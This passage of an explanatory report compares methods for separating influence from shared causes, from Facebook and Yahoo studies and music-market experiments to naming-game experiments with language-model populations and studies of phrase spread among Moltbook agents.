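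To deal with this, Aral and colleagues looked for pairs of users who were alike except that only one had a friend who had adopted. Matching people on 46 characteristics at once is impractical, so for each period they used a regression to combine the characteristics into a single number, called a propensity score, which estimates the probability that a user with those characteristics would have an adopter friend. If two people both have a score of 20% but only one has an adopter friend, then as far as the records show, which one has the friend is a matter of luck. The researchers paired each user who had an adopter friend with the user without one whose score was closest, discarded pairs whose scores were too far apart, and compared how many people in each group adopted.

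In the first two weeks, users with at least one adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt as users picked at random, but only about three times as likely as matched users. For users with four or more adopter friends, the estimated effect was seven times as large when they were compared with random users as when they were compared with matched users. Aral and colleagues estimated that earlier methods overstated influence by 300–700%.

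The error was largest at the start, because early adopters were especially similar to the friends who adopted with them. It was also larger for people with many adopter friends, because the people in such groups were unusually alike. The simple comparison is therefore least reliable when adoption starts suddenly or adopters are tightly clustered, which are the same patterns that would make an observer suspect contagion.

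The matched pairs also allow an estimate of how many people would have adopted anyway. If the pairs contain 20 exposed adopters and 10 unexposed ones, about half of the exposed adopters would have adopted without an adopter friend. Across all users with at least one adopter friend, Aral and colleagues attributed at most 49.8% of adoptions to influence.

They call this an upper bound because matching cannot account for unrecorded traits, and friends who saw the same advertisement, for example, will look as if they influenced each other. However, the true influence could exceed the bound, because the researchers matched users on their behavior up to and including the day of the comparison. If a friend's enthusiasm for Yahoo! Go first led someone to read more news on a phone, matching on phone use would remove part of the friend's influence along with the homophily. The result may also not apply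 to products that people use together, since Yahoo! Go was no more useful to someone whose friends had it.

A researcher with full logs could match agents far more closely than Yahoo users could be matched, by pairing agents that have the same model, files, operator and earlier notes. But such pairs may be rare on a live forum, because operators can write their own personas for their agents.

### Withholding links on Facebook

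Bakshy, who worked at Facebook, and his co-authors could decide at random who saw what, so they did not need to look for similar people. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues, 2012) reports their experiment on links to web pages in the News Feed, Facebook's list of friends' recent activity. For seven weeks in 2010, whenever the feed was about to show someone a link that a friend had shared, a program randomly assigned that combination of person and link to one of two conditions. In the "feed" condition, the link appeared as usual, and in the "no feed" condition, it never appeared in that person's feed, even if other friends shared it later.

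The experiment covered 253 million people, 76 million links and 1.17 billion person-link pairs. The program withheld links from so few people that, on average, a link still reached over 99% of its potential audience.

People who could see a link in their feed shared it 0.191% of the time, and people from whom Facebook withheld it shared it 0.025% of the time. Contagion through the feed, defined as the difference between these two probabilities, was therefore 0.166 percentage points. The lower figure is the base rate, which neither the Flickr nor the Yahoo study could observe. It implies that about one in eight people who shared a link after seeing it would have shared it anyway.

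Results for the people from whom Facebook withheld a link also show why timing and numbers of friends are weak evidence of influence. When these people shared a link that a friend had already shared, the median delay was 20 hours, against 6 hours for people who could see it in their feed. Influence made sharing faster, but even without the feed, friends often shared the same link within a day of each other. People who were not shown the link were also more likely to share it if several friends had done so, presumably because those friends read the same sites or because the page interested people like them.

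Closeness misleads in the same way. Among people with one friend who had shared a link, those who had received three comments from that friend were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. In the "no feed" condition, the ratio was 3.84. Close friends influence each other more, but closeness predicted common sources even better than it predicted influence.

Bakshy and colleagues could not observe what happened outside Facebook. If a friend emailed the link to someone whose feed did not show it, any resulting share would be part of the base rate. The difference between the two conditions is therefore a lower bound on the influence of friends through all channels. The experiment also withheld the link itself, not just the friend's name, so it can't separate the effect of a friend's recommendation from the effect of learning that the page existed. Because nearly everyone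 else still received the link, the result describes only one step, from a friend to a reader, and doesn't show how far the link would have travelled if the friend had never posted it.

#### Checking the corrections against the experiment

Most researchers can't withhold posts, so it is useful to know whether matching on recorded traits gives the same answer as an experiment. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, tested this on data from the Facebook experiment. They kept the people who had seen the links but replaced the randomly chosen control group with 677 million person-link pairs in which the person had not seen a friend share the link in ordinary use of Facebook. They then used propensity scores to correct for differences between the groups, adding more and more information about each person.

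For the links they analysed, the experiment itself showed that seeing a friend's link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it. The other estimates were all higher:

| Information used for the correction | Times as likely to share |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | 22 |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
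| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All of these | 7.4 |

Adjusting for age and gender, which many studies rely on, removed little of the error. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how many links from the same website the person had shared in the previous six months. With all the information included, the estimate was within 10% of the experimental result and statistically indistinguishable from it. Records can therefore give nearly the right answer if they include earlier behavior of the same kind.

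But this worked only for websites that people had already been sharing. For the fifth of websites that had been least popular before the experiment, all the corrections left a similar, large bias, because almost nobody had shared anything from those sites before. Yahoo! Go was new too, so Aral and colleagues' 49.8% may be well above the true share, although their data on phone use may have captured some of the relevant taste. The same problem arises with a phrase that has just appeared on an agent forum, because no agent has a record of using it and the agents' other habits may predict its use poorly. Eckles and Bakshy warn against relying on such corrections for rare or new behaviors.

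Randomly withholding posts requires control of the feed. Moltbook's owner could do it by dropping a post from the feeds of randomly chosen agents. Outsiders can do it only with agents whose feeds they assemble themselves, as researchers do in simulated forums. Once Facebook withheld a link from someone, it stayed withheld, and that rule matters even more for agents that come back every half hour. The researcher would also have to remove comments that quote the post. With a complete log of an agent's context, though, the researcher could detect a link that arrived by some other route, which Facebook could not do.

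### Releasing the same songs into eight worlds

An experiment on individual readers can show that people influence each other without showing how much this changes what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) examined the effect on popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked. They rated each song they listened to and could then download it for free.

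The website randomly placed a fifth of the participants in an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent condition. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them by popularity, which made others' choices much more conspicuous.

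If a song succeeds only because people like it, their shared taste is a common cause, and the song should do about equally well in all eight worlds because random assignment makes the groups similar. If people follow each other's choices, a few early downloads can put a song ahead in one world but not in another.

Even without influence, two crowds of 700 people will not download exactly the same songs, so Salganik and colleagues needed to know how much difference chance alone produces. For each song, they took its share of all downloads in each world and averaged the differences between every pair of worlds. If a song had 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in two others, the differences would be 3, 3 and 0 points, and the average 2 points. They then split the independent participants at random into two halves of about 700, calculated the difference in each song's share between the halves,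 and repeated this 1,000 times.

In both runs, the worlds differed from each other significantly more than the random halves did. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* quotes Watts, who wrote that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Taste still mattered, since the songs that did best in the independent condition never did very badly and the worst never did very well. The songs in between could have almost any result.

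Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. Measuring inequality matters because worlds can agree with each other even when influence is strong. If almost everyone already prefers the same song, it will get the most early downloads in every world, and influence will then increase its lead. This may be what usually happens among agents that share a model. The motif the model tends to produce would be the most common in each copy of a forum, and only a comparison with agents that read nothing from each other would show whether reading had made it more common.

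The worlds were more unequal and less predictable in the second run, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to the stronger signal. But the runs differed in more than the display. The researchers recruited from different parts of the teenagers' site, and 36% of participants were female in the first run compared with 74% in the second. Listing songs by popularity also puts the leaders at the top of the page, where people may click on them for convenience and not because others liked them. On a forum that ranks posts by votes, the effects of position and of seeing what others liked both count as contagion, because other agents' choices determine what each agent reads.

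A more common worry about online experiments is that participants talk to each other. The researchers could not isolate participants, so they discarded data from anyone who had heard about a specific song or band from a friend. They also discarded everything a participant did after logging off or after two hours. Any remaining contact between participants in different worlds would have made those worlds more alike, so the true differences were probably at least as large as the measured ones.

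A later experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested the effect of popularity more directly. Its 12,207 participants used a similar music site on which the researchers had inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The participants' taste cannot explain that, because the researchers had reversed the ranking their taste had produced.

To run parallel worlds with agents, a researcher must start the same forum several times. This is easier than with people in one respect, because the researcher can put exact copies of the same agents, with the same models, files and notes, into every world. People can hear a song for the first time only once, so each world needs a different crowd. The researcher can also add a version in which the agents cannot read each other. Copies of an agent will still vary their wording at random, so a single pair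 of worlds would not be enough. Every world must also be exposed to the same outside events, or a news story that reaches only one of them will look like influence. Outsiders would have to build their own forum to do this, because Moltbook has only one history and they don't have its agents' files.

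## The naming game: conventions formed or recalled

The best-known experiment on parallel populations of agents uses the naming game, a standard model of how a population can agree on a word without anyone choosing it for them. Players meet in pairs, each proposes a name, and both do better if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it, and whole populations settled on a single name. Critics replied that the models may only have been repeating material about such games from their training data.

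### How 24 agents settle on a letter

A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, usually from a population of 24. Each agent chooses a name from a pool, usually ten letters of the alphabet, without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The prompt gives each agent these rules, the letters in random order and a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. It describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and does not mention a population, so an agent has no direct sign that its partner keeps changing.

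All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1). At first they seldom matched, since two agents choosing at random from ten letters agree one time in ten. Populations on three of the models had settled on one letter by round 15, while those on Llama 2 took longer. If a round is 24 pairings, as in the team's later papers, 15 rounds is about 30 games per agent. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

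Ashery and colleagues also measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after particular short histories, in a version of the game with only the letters Q and M. An agent that chose Q in its only previous game picks M next with probability 0.951 if its partner chose M, and 0.003 if its partner chose Q. The two prompts differ only in the partner's choice and the resulting points, so the difference is a direct estimate of contagion. The partner's output raises the chance of M by about 95 percentage points. However, agents in this game earn points for matching, while nobody on a forum earns points for repeating a phrase, so we should not expect a similar effect on Moltbook.

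### A bias that appears only in groups

Some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and should win about equally often. Sometimes the cause is the agents' base rate of choosing each letter. With the whole alphabet to choose from, Llama 3 agents with an empty memory overwhelmingly pick A, and their populations settle on A.

The results for Q and M are harder to explain, because agents with an empty memory chose the two letters about equally often. The table shows how often they picked M, which letter their populations then settled on, and how many stubborn agents it took to overturn each letter (a test described below).

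| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a preference that groups show but individuals tested alone do not. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of it, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, but on F in only 24 of 40 when the choice was between F and J.

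In Llama 3.1, the bias toward M first appears in the third game. After one game, an agent nearly always repeats a letter that matched and drops one that didn't, about equally for both letters. After two failures, it favors M. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M goes back to M with probability 0.848, while an agent that played Q against M and then M against Q goes back to Q with probability only 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Taking the likely histories together, an agent picks M in its third game with probability 0.563. From then on, agents meet M a little more often in successful games, so they choose it more and its lead grows.

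So collective bias is also a tendency of the shared model, which every agent has before it interacts with any other. Testing agents with empty memories misses this tendency because it has no effect until they have a history to react to. It doesn't seem to depend on particular letters. Ashery and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of random six-character strings, after checking that agents had no initial preference between them, and populations were still biased towards one string.

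### Overturning a convention

To test how firmly a population holds its letter, Ashery and colleagues started it in full agreement, with every agent remembering only successes. They then added committed agents, which propose the other letter in every game. The whole population switched if there were enough of them, and otherwise settled into a mixture of the two letters. Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. Among the AI populations, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 populations that had agreed on Q to 67% for Llama 2 populations that had agreed on M.

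These runs are a controlled comparison. On three of the four models, populations without committed agents kept their letter. Populations with the same model, prompt and memories switched once enough committed agents joined, so the committed agents caused the switch. The comparison can't show this for Llama 3.1 populations that start on Q, because they move to M even without committed agents. Anyone who added a few agents committed to M to such a population would have wrongly credited them with the switch.

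The exact thresholds deserve little weight. Ashery and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the number of committed agents needed varies with population size, the model and the competing names, and in small populations can vary substantially between runs.

The position of the committed agents also matters. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities measured on four models, with each agent playing only with its neighbors in a network. In the network with the most unequal numbers of neighbors, the median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. If the same holds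 on a forum where many agents read a few popular authors, a handful of those authors could change a habit that hundreds of ordinary posters could not.

### The objection that models recall the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offered a more mundane explanation. Data leakage means that a model was trained on the test material, and the training text of any large model probably includes research on coordination games. A model that recognizes such a game from the payoffs may act on learned patterns of how players usually behave and how the game usually ends. Its behavior would look the same as a convention forming, which is why the title describes the two as "observationally equivalent".

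Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the set-up resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and the researchers checked its sorting by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would end, though many managed that too.

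But the questions were leading. The first prompts the model to name a theory, and the third presupposes that the game converges. A model that can identify the game when someone asks may still not use that knowledge when it plays. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would settle the matter, because the payoff structure would still reveal which game it is. They suggest either inventing a game that no model can have seen, which they admit is difficult, or looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes the game.

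Barrie and Törnberg also object to a pruning rule they found in the experiment's code. The rule is from the classic naming game, where each player keeps a list of names, and when two players match, both delete every name except the one that matched. If the code narrows an agent's list after every match, they argue, it's trivial that the agent keeps choosing the same name.

### The reply

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. They asked each model five times, and every answer was one player. A model recalling research on naming games should have answered that it was playing against a population, since nearly all of that research concerns populations. This is a fair point against the strongest version of the objection,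 in which the models have learned that populations converge and play accordingly. But the prompt mentions only two players, so the models may have based their answers on that.

The reply's next argument is better. In Barrie and Törnberg's test, GPT-4.1 predicted that rational players would "lock in" their first successful choice. If agents did that, different pairs would lock in different letters and the population would never agree. But a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on M, and then played M against a partner who chose Q, switched to Q 84% of the time. Even so, the agents could have learned this behavior in training, since repeating what worked and changing what failed is a well-known strategy.

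The authors also argue that committed minorities could not overturn a convention if the models were following a script towards a fixed result. The minorities' success shows that agents respond to their partners' choices, but not where that habit came from. A model that had learned from game theory to match its partner would also give way to a committed minority.

The reply's most surprising evidence is that the Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M unaided. Every agent remembered five successes with Q, so a player following the textbook strategy would have stayed with Q. The switch therefore counts against the idea that the agents were recalling the best strategy. But it also shows how strong a common cause the shared model can be, because the model's bias towards M outweighed everything the agents had experienced. The reply uses the switch only as evidence against recall.

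Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the pruning rule is a standard part of the game and treats all names alike, so it can't explain why one name wins more often than another. That is right about collective bias, but it doesn't show that populations would converge without the rule. Later experiments do show this. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues, who include the original team, asked four models how likely they were to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulated agents had no list to prune, only a record of their most recent games, and almost all of the populations agreed on a word.

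Independent researchers got a more mixed result. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each had three fixed partners, with the same payoffs, ten letters and no pruning. Over 432 runs, the typical population was using three or fewer letters after about 200 pairings, but only a minority of populations had agreed on one. Longer memories left more letters in use. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they were in a "coordination game", so this experiment can't address the worry about recognition.

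De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. Their prompt mentions no points, partner or history, so a model has very little to recognise as a coordination game. The agent sees its own list of words and a new word, and answers yes or no to whether the new word should join the list. Populations of 150 agents still reached a single word on three small open models, except that one model at its least random setting still had several words in use when the simulation ended. But the program prunes both lists after every yes, and that rule brings a population to agreement even when the agents are simple programs. The two other experiments removed the pruning but kept the payoffs. An experiment with neither payoffs nor pruning would answer both of Barrie and Törnberg's objections.

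### What recall could explain

If Barrie and Törnberg are right, every agent plays by a rule that its model learned from the research literature, such as "repeat what worked". That rule would be a common cause, since the agents all have it from the start, and it would explain why they coordinate so readily. But the rule doesn't determine which letter they choose. Two agents that know the rule but have no history still match only one time in ten. To reach full agreement, they have to see and copy each other's choices, even if recall explains why they copy.

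Other evidence suggests that this readiness is common to many models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 histories from their runs to models from two other companies and asked what they would choose next. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini did so 94.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The models may agree because their training data is similar or because the payoffs make one choice obviously better. In either case, a mixed population of models would probably coordinate too.

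Claude populations with the same model, prompt and letters settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14. The runs differed only by chance and in how the agents responded to one another's choices. Different outcomes from the same start are a sign of influence, as they were for the songs that succeeded in one world and failed in another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a similar sign within single runs, where identical agents in different parts of a network could end up with different letters.

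### Large populations of one model

The reply stresses that populations do not always converge on the same name. But in later work by the same team, Flint and colleagues found that one word wins more often as the population grows, and above a certain size it wins every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6% of runs in the smallest of four populations and all of them in the largest.

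In a small group, luck can give either word an early lead. If 24 agents each start by picking one of two words with equal probability, the share choosing a given word will typically be about 10 percentage points above or below half. With 10,000 agents it will be within about half a point, and even a slight bias in the model is enough to decide the result. This bias can also run against the agents' first choices. Llama agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The bias also differs between models. Populations on two models favored "her" over "his" and populations on two others favored "his", although agents on all four had nearly the same preferences when tested alone.

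In large populations, the shared model determines which word wins as well as how ready agents are to coordinate. Each agent's use of the winning word still depends on contagion, because an isolated agent would keep choosing it at its base rate, which might be about half the time. Parallel worlds with large populations therefore settle on the same word even though influence is strong.

Who meets whom can occasionally change which word wins. Passaro and colleagues tested 42 combinations of model and word pair in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs regardless of the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The model and the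 words were the same, so the difference must come from the pattern of contact.

A shared model can also make some messages more contagious than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents that decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. All the agents used the small open model Milstral 7B and were prompted to maximize engagement. If one of three followed accounts had shared a post in favor of gun rights, an agent shared it with probability 0.82. For three other posts, on migration and the police, the probability was at most 0.23. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, accounts followed and accounts that had shared, and used the answers to predict quite accurately how far each post would spread among 1,000 agents.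 In a sparse network, the gun-rights post could jump from about 1.6% of the agents to about 73%, while the other three grew only gradually as more agents shared them at the start. The posts spread by contagion, since an agent saw one only after an account it followed had shared it, but the agents' shared model determined which post could make such a jump.

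## Shared phrases on Moltbook: reading spread from text records

Researchers who study Moltbook have to use the posts to infer how phrases spread, whereas in the naming game researchers write the prompts and so know which choices each agent has seen. Several of those studying Moltbook use a public dataset that Gautam, Olstad and colleagues built by continually requesting data from the site (*The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, 2026). It contains agents' profiles, posts and comments, details of the submolts, regular snapshots of activity and counts of common words. None of these shows which posts an agent read.

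### Counting shared phrases as cascades

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for spread among the 90,704 agents active between 28 January and 20 February 2026. Their program searched for runs of two to five words that at least two agents had used. It treated all the posts that shared a run as an information cascade, a term for a chain in which people pass something on to one another. It labeled the earliest post the seed and ordered the rest by date. The program found 10,323 cascades, with 8,585,511 adoptions in total. Of the cascades, 10,000 were shared phrases, 317 were skills (files that agents can install), and six were habits of style or formatting.

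This procedure never checks whether a later author saw an earlier post. If two agents independently write "at the end", the procedure counts them as a cascade and treats whichever posted first as the seed. Even rare phrases recur on a large site, though Yee and Koh argue that longer phrases are unlikely to arise independently. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a certain phrase during the three weeks, and no agent reads any other. On average, about nine of the 90,704 agents will write it, and the chance that at least two do is 99.9%. Elsewhere, the paper sets the minimum at five agents, and the chance of reaching that is still about 95%.

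The totals suggest that many of the cascades are ordinary language. They come to about 95 adoptions per agent, although 93.5% of the agents belonged to a barely active periphery. The largest cascade had 48,858 adoptions, more than half the number of agents. A pair of common words seems much more likely than a catchphrase to appear that widely within three weeks. The count of exactly 10,000 phrases also looks like a software limit, since so many agents must share far more phrases than that.

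Yee and Koh found that cascade sizes follow a power law, with many small cascades and a few very large ones, and that the exponent of 2.57 is in the usual range for cascades among people. But the frequencies of words and phrases in ordinary text also follow power laws (Zipf's law), so the cascade sizes could have this distribution even if no agent had read another's posts.

Phrase matching is better evidence when the match is long or odd, like the misspelled tags on Flickr. The 317 skills are the best case because the program compared hashes of the files' contents, so only identical files matched. Two agents are very unlikely to write the same file independently, but they may have downloaded it from the same website or received it from the same operator.

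### An adoption curve without a record of reading

Yee and Koh then estimated how the probability p of adopting a phrase depends on E, the number of times an agent had been exposed to it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.88 + 0.328·E − 0.0074·E²

The equation gives these probabilities:

| Recorded exposures | Probability of adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 1.04% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 22 | 22.3% |
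| 44 | 0.84% |

The model estimates a base rate of 0.75%, the chance that an agent with no recorded exposure adopts a phrase. If the difference between the first two rows were causal, one exposure would add 0.28 percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the agents that adopted a phrase after one exposure would have used it anyway. The probability peaks at 0.328 / (2 × 0.0074), or about 22 exposures, and falls almost to the base rate by 44. That fall may come only from the form of the equation, because a curve with a negative squared term must eventually turn down.

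Yee and Koh read the negative squared term as "saturating contagion", in which each exposure adds less than the one before. This is true of the log odds but not of the probability, which rises by 0.28 percentage points with the first exposure and by about 1.4 with the tenth. The fitted probability therefore accelerates over the first several exposures, which is the pattern Yee and Koh say their result rules out.

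Yee and Koh's second model estimates the rate at which agents that have not yet used a phrase begin to use it. Its hazard ratio of 0.53 means that each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate. After ten exposures the rate would be below 0.2% of its initial value, whereas in the first model ten exposures make adoption nearly twelve times as likely. Yee and Koh consider the two results consistent because agents become less responsive in both. But saturation means that each further exposure increases adoption by less, while a hazard ratio below 1 means that even the first exposure is associated with a lower adoption rate.

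The second model's sample may explain the contradiction. Yee and Koh fitted it to 100 randomly chosen cascades and 286,125 observations. With 90,704 agents, 100 cascades give over nine million combinations of agent and phrase, so the model covers at most about 3% of them. Adoptions make up 43% of the observations, so most agents that never used a phrase are missing. Selection over time is also a problem, because agents inclined to use a phrase tend to do so early, when few others have used it, and the agents left when the count is high are the least inclined. The hazard ratio could therefore fall below 1 even if exposure did nothing.

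Both models also depend on what counts as an exposure. Yee and Koh keep a running total of exposures as the cascade progresses. The archive doesn't record what agents read, so the total can only reflect what other agents had posted, whether or not those posts appeared in a given agent's feed.

Such a total can look like evidence of influence when it only reflects how common a phrase is. Suppose 100 agents each post once, in turn, without reading anything. Each has a 2% chance of using one phrase and a 20% chance of using another. By the time the 51st agent posts, the first phrase has appeared about once and the second about ten times. An analyst who pools the two phrases will find that agents with ten "exposures" are ten times as likely to adopt a phrase as agents with one. Counting only posts by agents that had interacted with each other would not remove the problem, because common phrases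 are common among those agents too.

The archive does not record which model each agent runs on, so it also cannot show whether agents that share a phrase share a model. Yee and Koh acknowledge that if some model families repeat certain wordings more than others, the mix of models could distort their results. They suggest getting model information from the platform or running experiments that control the mix. They also describe all their associations as non-causal, which is hard to reconcile with calling the pattern contagion.

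### Stable on average, with little movement by individuals

Phrase matching misses cases where an agent picks up an idea and restates it in its own words. Embeddings can detect these cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. But two posts about the same topic will also score as similar even if neither author has read the other's post.

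Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, applied embeddings to 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. They first removed posts that appeared verbatim more than 1,000 times. They define socialization as a change in an agent's behavior that comes from sustained interaction with other agents and goes beyond what would have happened anyway. This is close to this report's definition of contagion.

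One test of whether the site as a whole was converging compared the average embedding of each day's posts. Within a few days, the averages were nearly identical from one day to the next. Individual posts remained quite different from one another, with an average similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2, according to a chart in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

These two results fit together easily, because averaging removes the differences between posts. If any two posts have an average similarity of r and each day has N posts, the similarity between two days' averages is about

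r / (r + (1 − r)/N)

With r at 0.15, the average posts of two days would have a similarity of 0.89 if each day had 44 posts, and above 0.999 if each had 10,000. The number of posts grew rapidly in the first days, so the daily averages would have become more alike even if no agent had changed what it wrote. Two other measures suggest that the posts were not converging. The similarity between a post and its ten closest matches rose for about three days and then stopped rising. New phrases also kept appearing and old ones kept vanishing, although rare phrases come and go in any body of text.

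Li, Li and Zhou then compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. The most active agents changed least, partly because an average over many posts varies less. The researchers also tested whether an agent's next ten posts moved towards the best-scoring of its previous ten and away from the worst-scoring. The results looked the same as when they shuffled the scores at random.

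Their test of comments is the most useful one for detecting contagion, because an agent that comments on a post has usually read it. They measured how similar the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20 posts were to the post it had commented on. They did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, to account for news stories that draw everyone towards the same topic. On average, agents moved no closer to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for the random posts.

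This is good evidence that a comment seldom changes an agent's general subject matter, but weaker evidence about whether the agent picks up a single phrase or joke. If one of the 20 later posts closely restated the original, with a similarity of 0.8 instead of the typical 0.15, the average would rise by only about 0.03. The test also includes only agents that had posted at least 40 times in less than two weeks, and some of those are probably scripts that read nothing. The ten most active commenter names, one of which is a label for deleted accounts, account for about 42% of all comments.

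Influence did not accumulate in a few agents. For each day, Li, Li and Zhou drew a network of who commented on whom and calculated PageRank, a score that is high for agents that attract comments from other high-scoring agents. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five received comments that named an account or post, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other.

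Li, Li and Zhou conclude that an agent's writing seems to come from its model or initial prompt. Their results fit that explanation, but they could not test it because they had no information about models or prompts. Agents could still pick up each other's vocabulary even if their choice of topic never changed.

The main finding agrees with *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, where long-standing agents did not grow more alike either. Posts became significantly more similar over time in 12 of that study's 42 submolts and significantly less similar in eight. Posts close to a submolt's typical content also tended to get higher scores. If votes lift those posts up the feed, a submolt will look more uniform to a visitor even though no author has changed.

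### Negative posts and the base rate of replies

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* examined whether negativity spreads, using 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from 27 January to 6 May. A classifier labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive, and agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 300. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones.

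The paper's main conclusion is that replies neutralise negativity, because 53.4% of the replies to negative texts were neutral and only 29.7% were negative. But 53.8% of all comments were neutral, so negative texts did not make neutral replies any more common. What changed was the rest:

| Replies | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| To negative posts or comments | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
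| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

Replies to negative texts were therefore about one and a half times as likely as other comments to be negative. When the researchers randomly reassigned the replies' labels, the negative share after negative texts fell to 19.6%, so chance does not explain the association. As with toxic comments, the cause could be influence or which agents such threads attract. The share fell to 23.5% when the researchers removed the most active tenth of agents, which suggests that a few busy accounts produced a good part of the association.

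The study found little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next. The average tone of a day's posts had a correlation of 0.55 with the tone of that day's comments and 0.54 with the tone of the next day's comments. The researchers had expected the second figure to be higher if moods spread slowly through the site. The correlations can't rule out fast spread, since an agent that wakes every 30 minutes can read a post and react to it within the same day. The 0.54 isn't evidence of delayed spread either, because today's posts will resemble both today's and tomorrow's comments if the site's tone drifts gradually for any reason.

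### Moltbook beside early Reddit

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of check, comparing Moltbook's first six months with human posts from the six months of 2008 after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. For each community, it averages the embeddings of up to 200 post titles. It defines the distance between two texts as 1 minus their similarity.

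Submolts were more alike than Reddit's communities, with an average distance between communities of 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit. The content of submolts also matched their names less well, and the mismatch grew over the period. This is roughly what we would expect if a few models wrote most of the posts across submolts. But the gap between the two averages is small, and Reddit's users of 2008 differ from Moltbook's agents in many other ways. Di Ciocco and colleagues did not know the agents' models or prompts, so they could not tell how much of the similarity came from a shared model.

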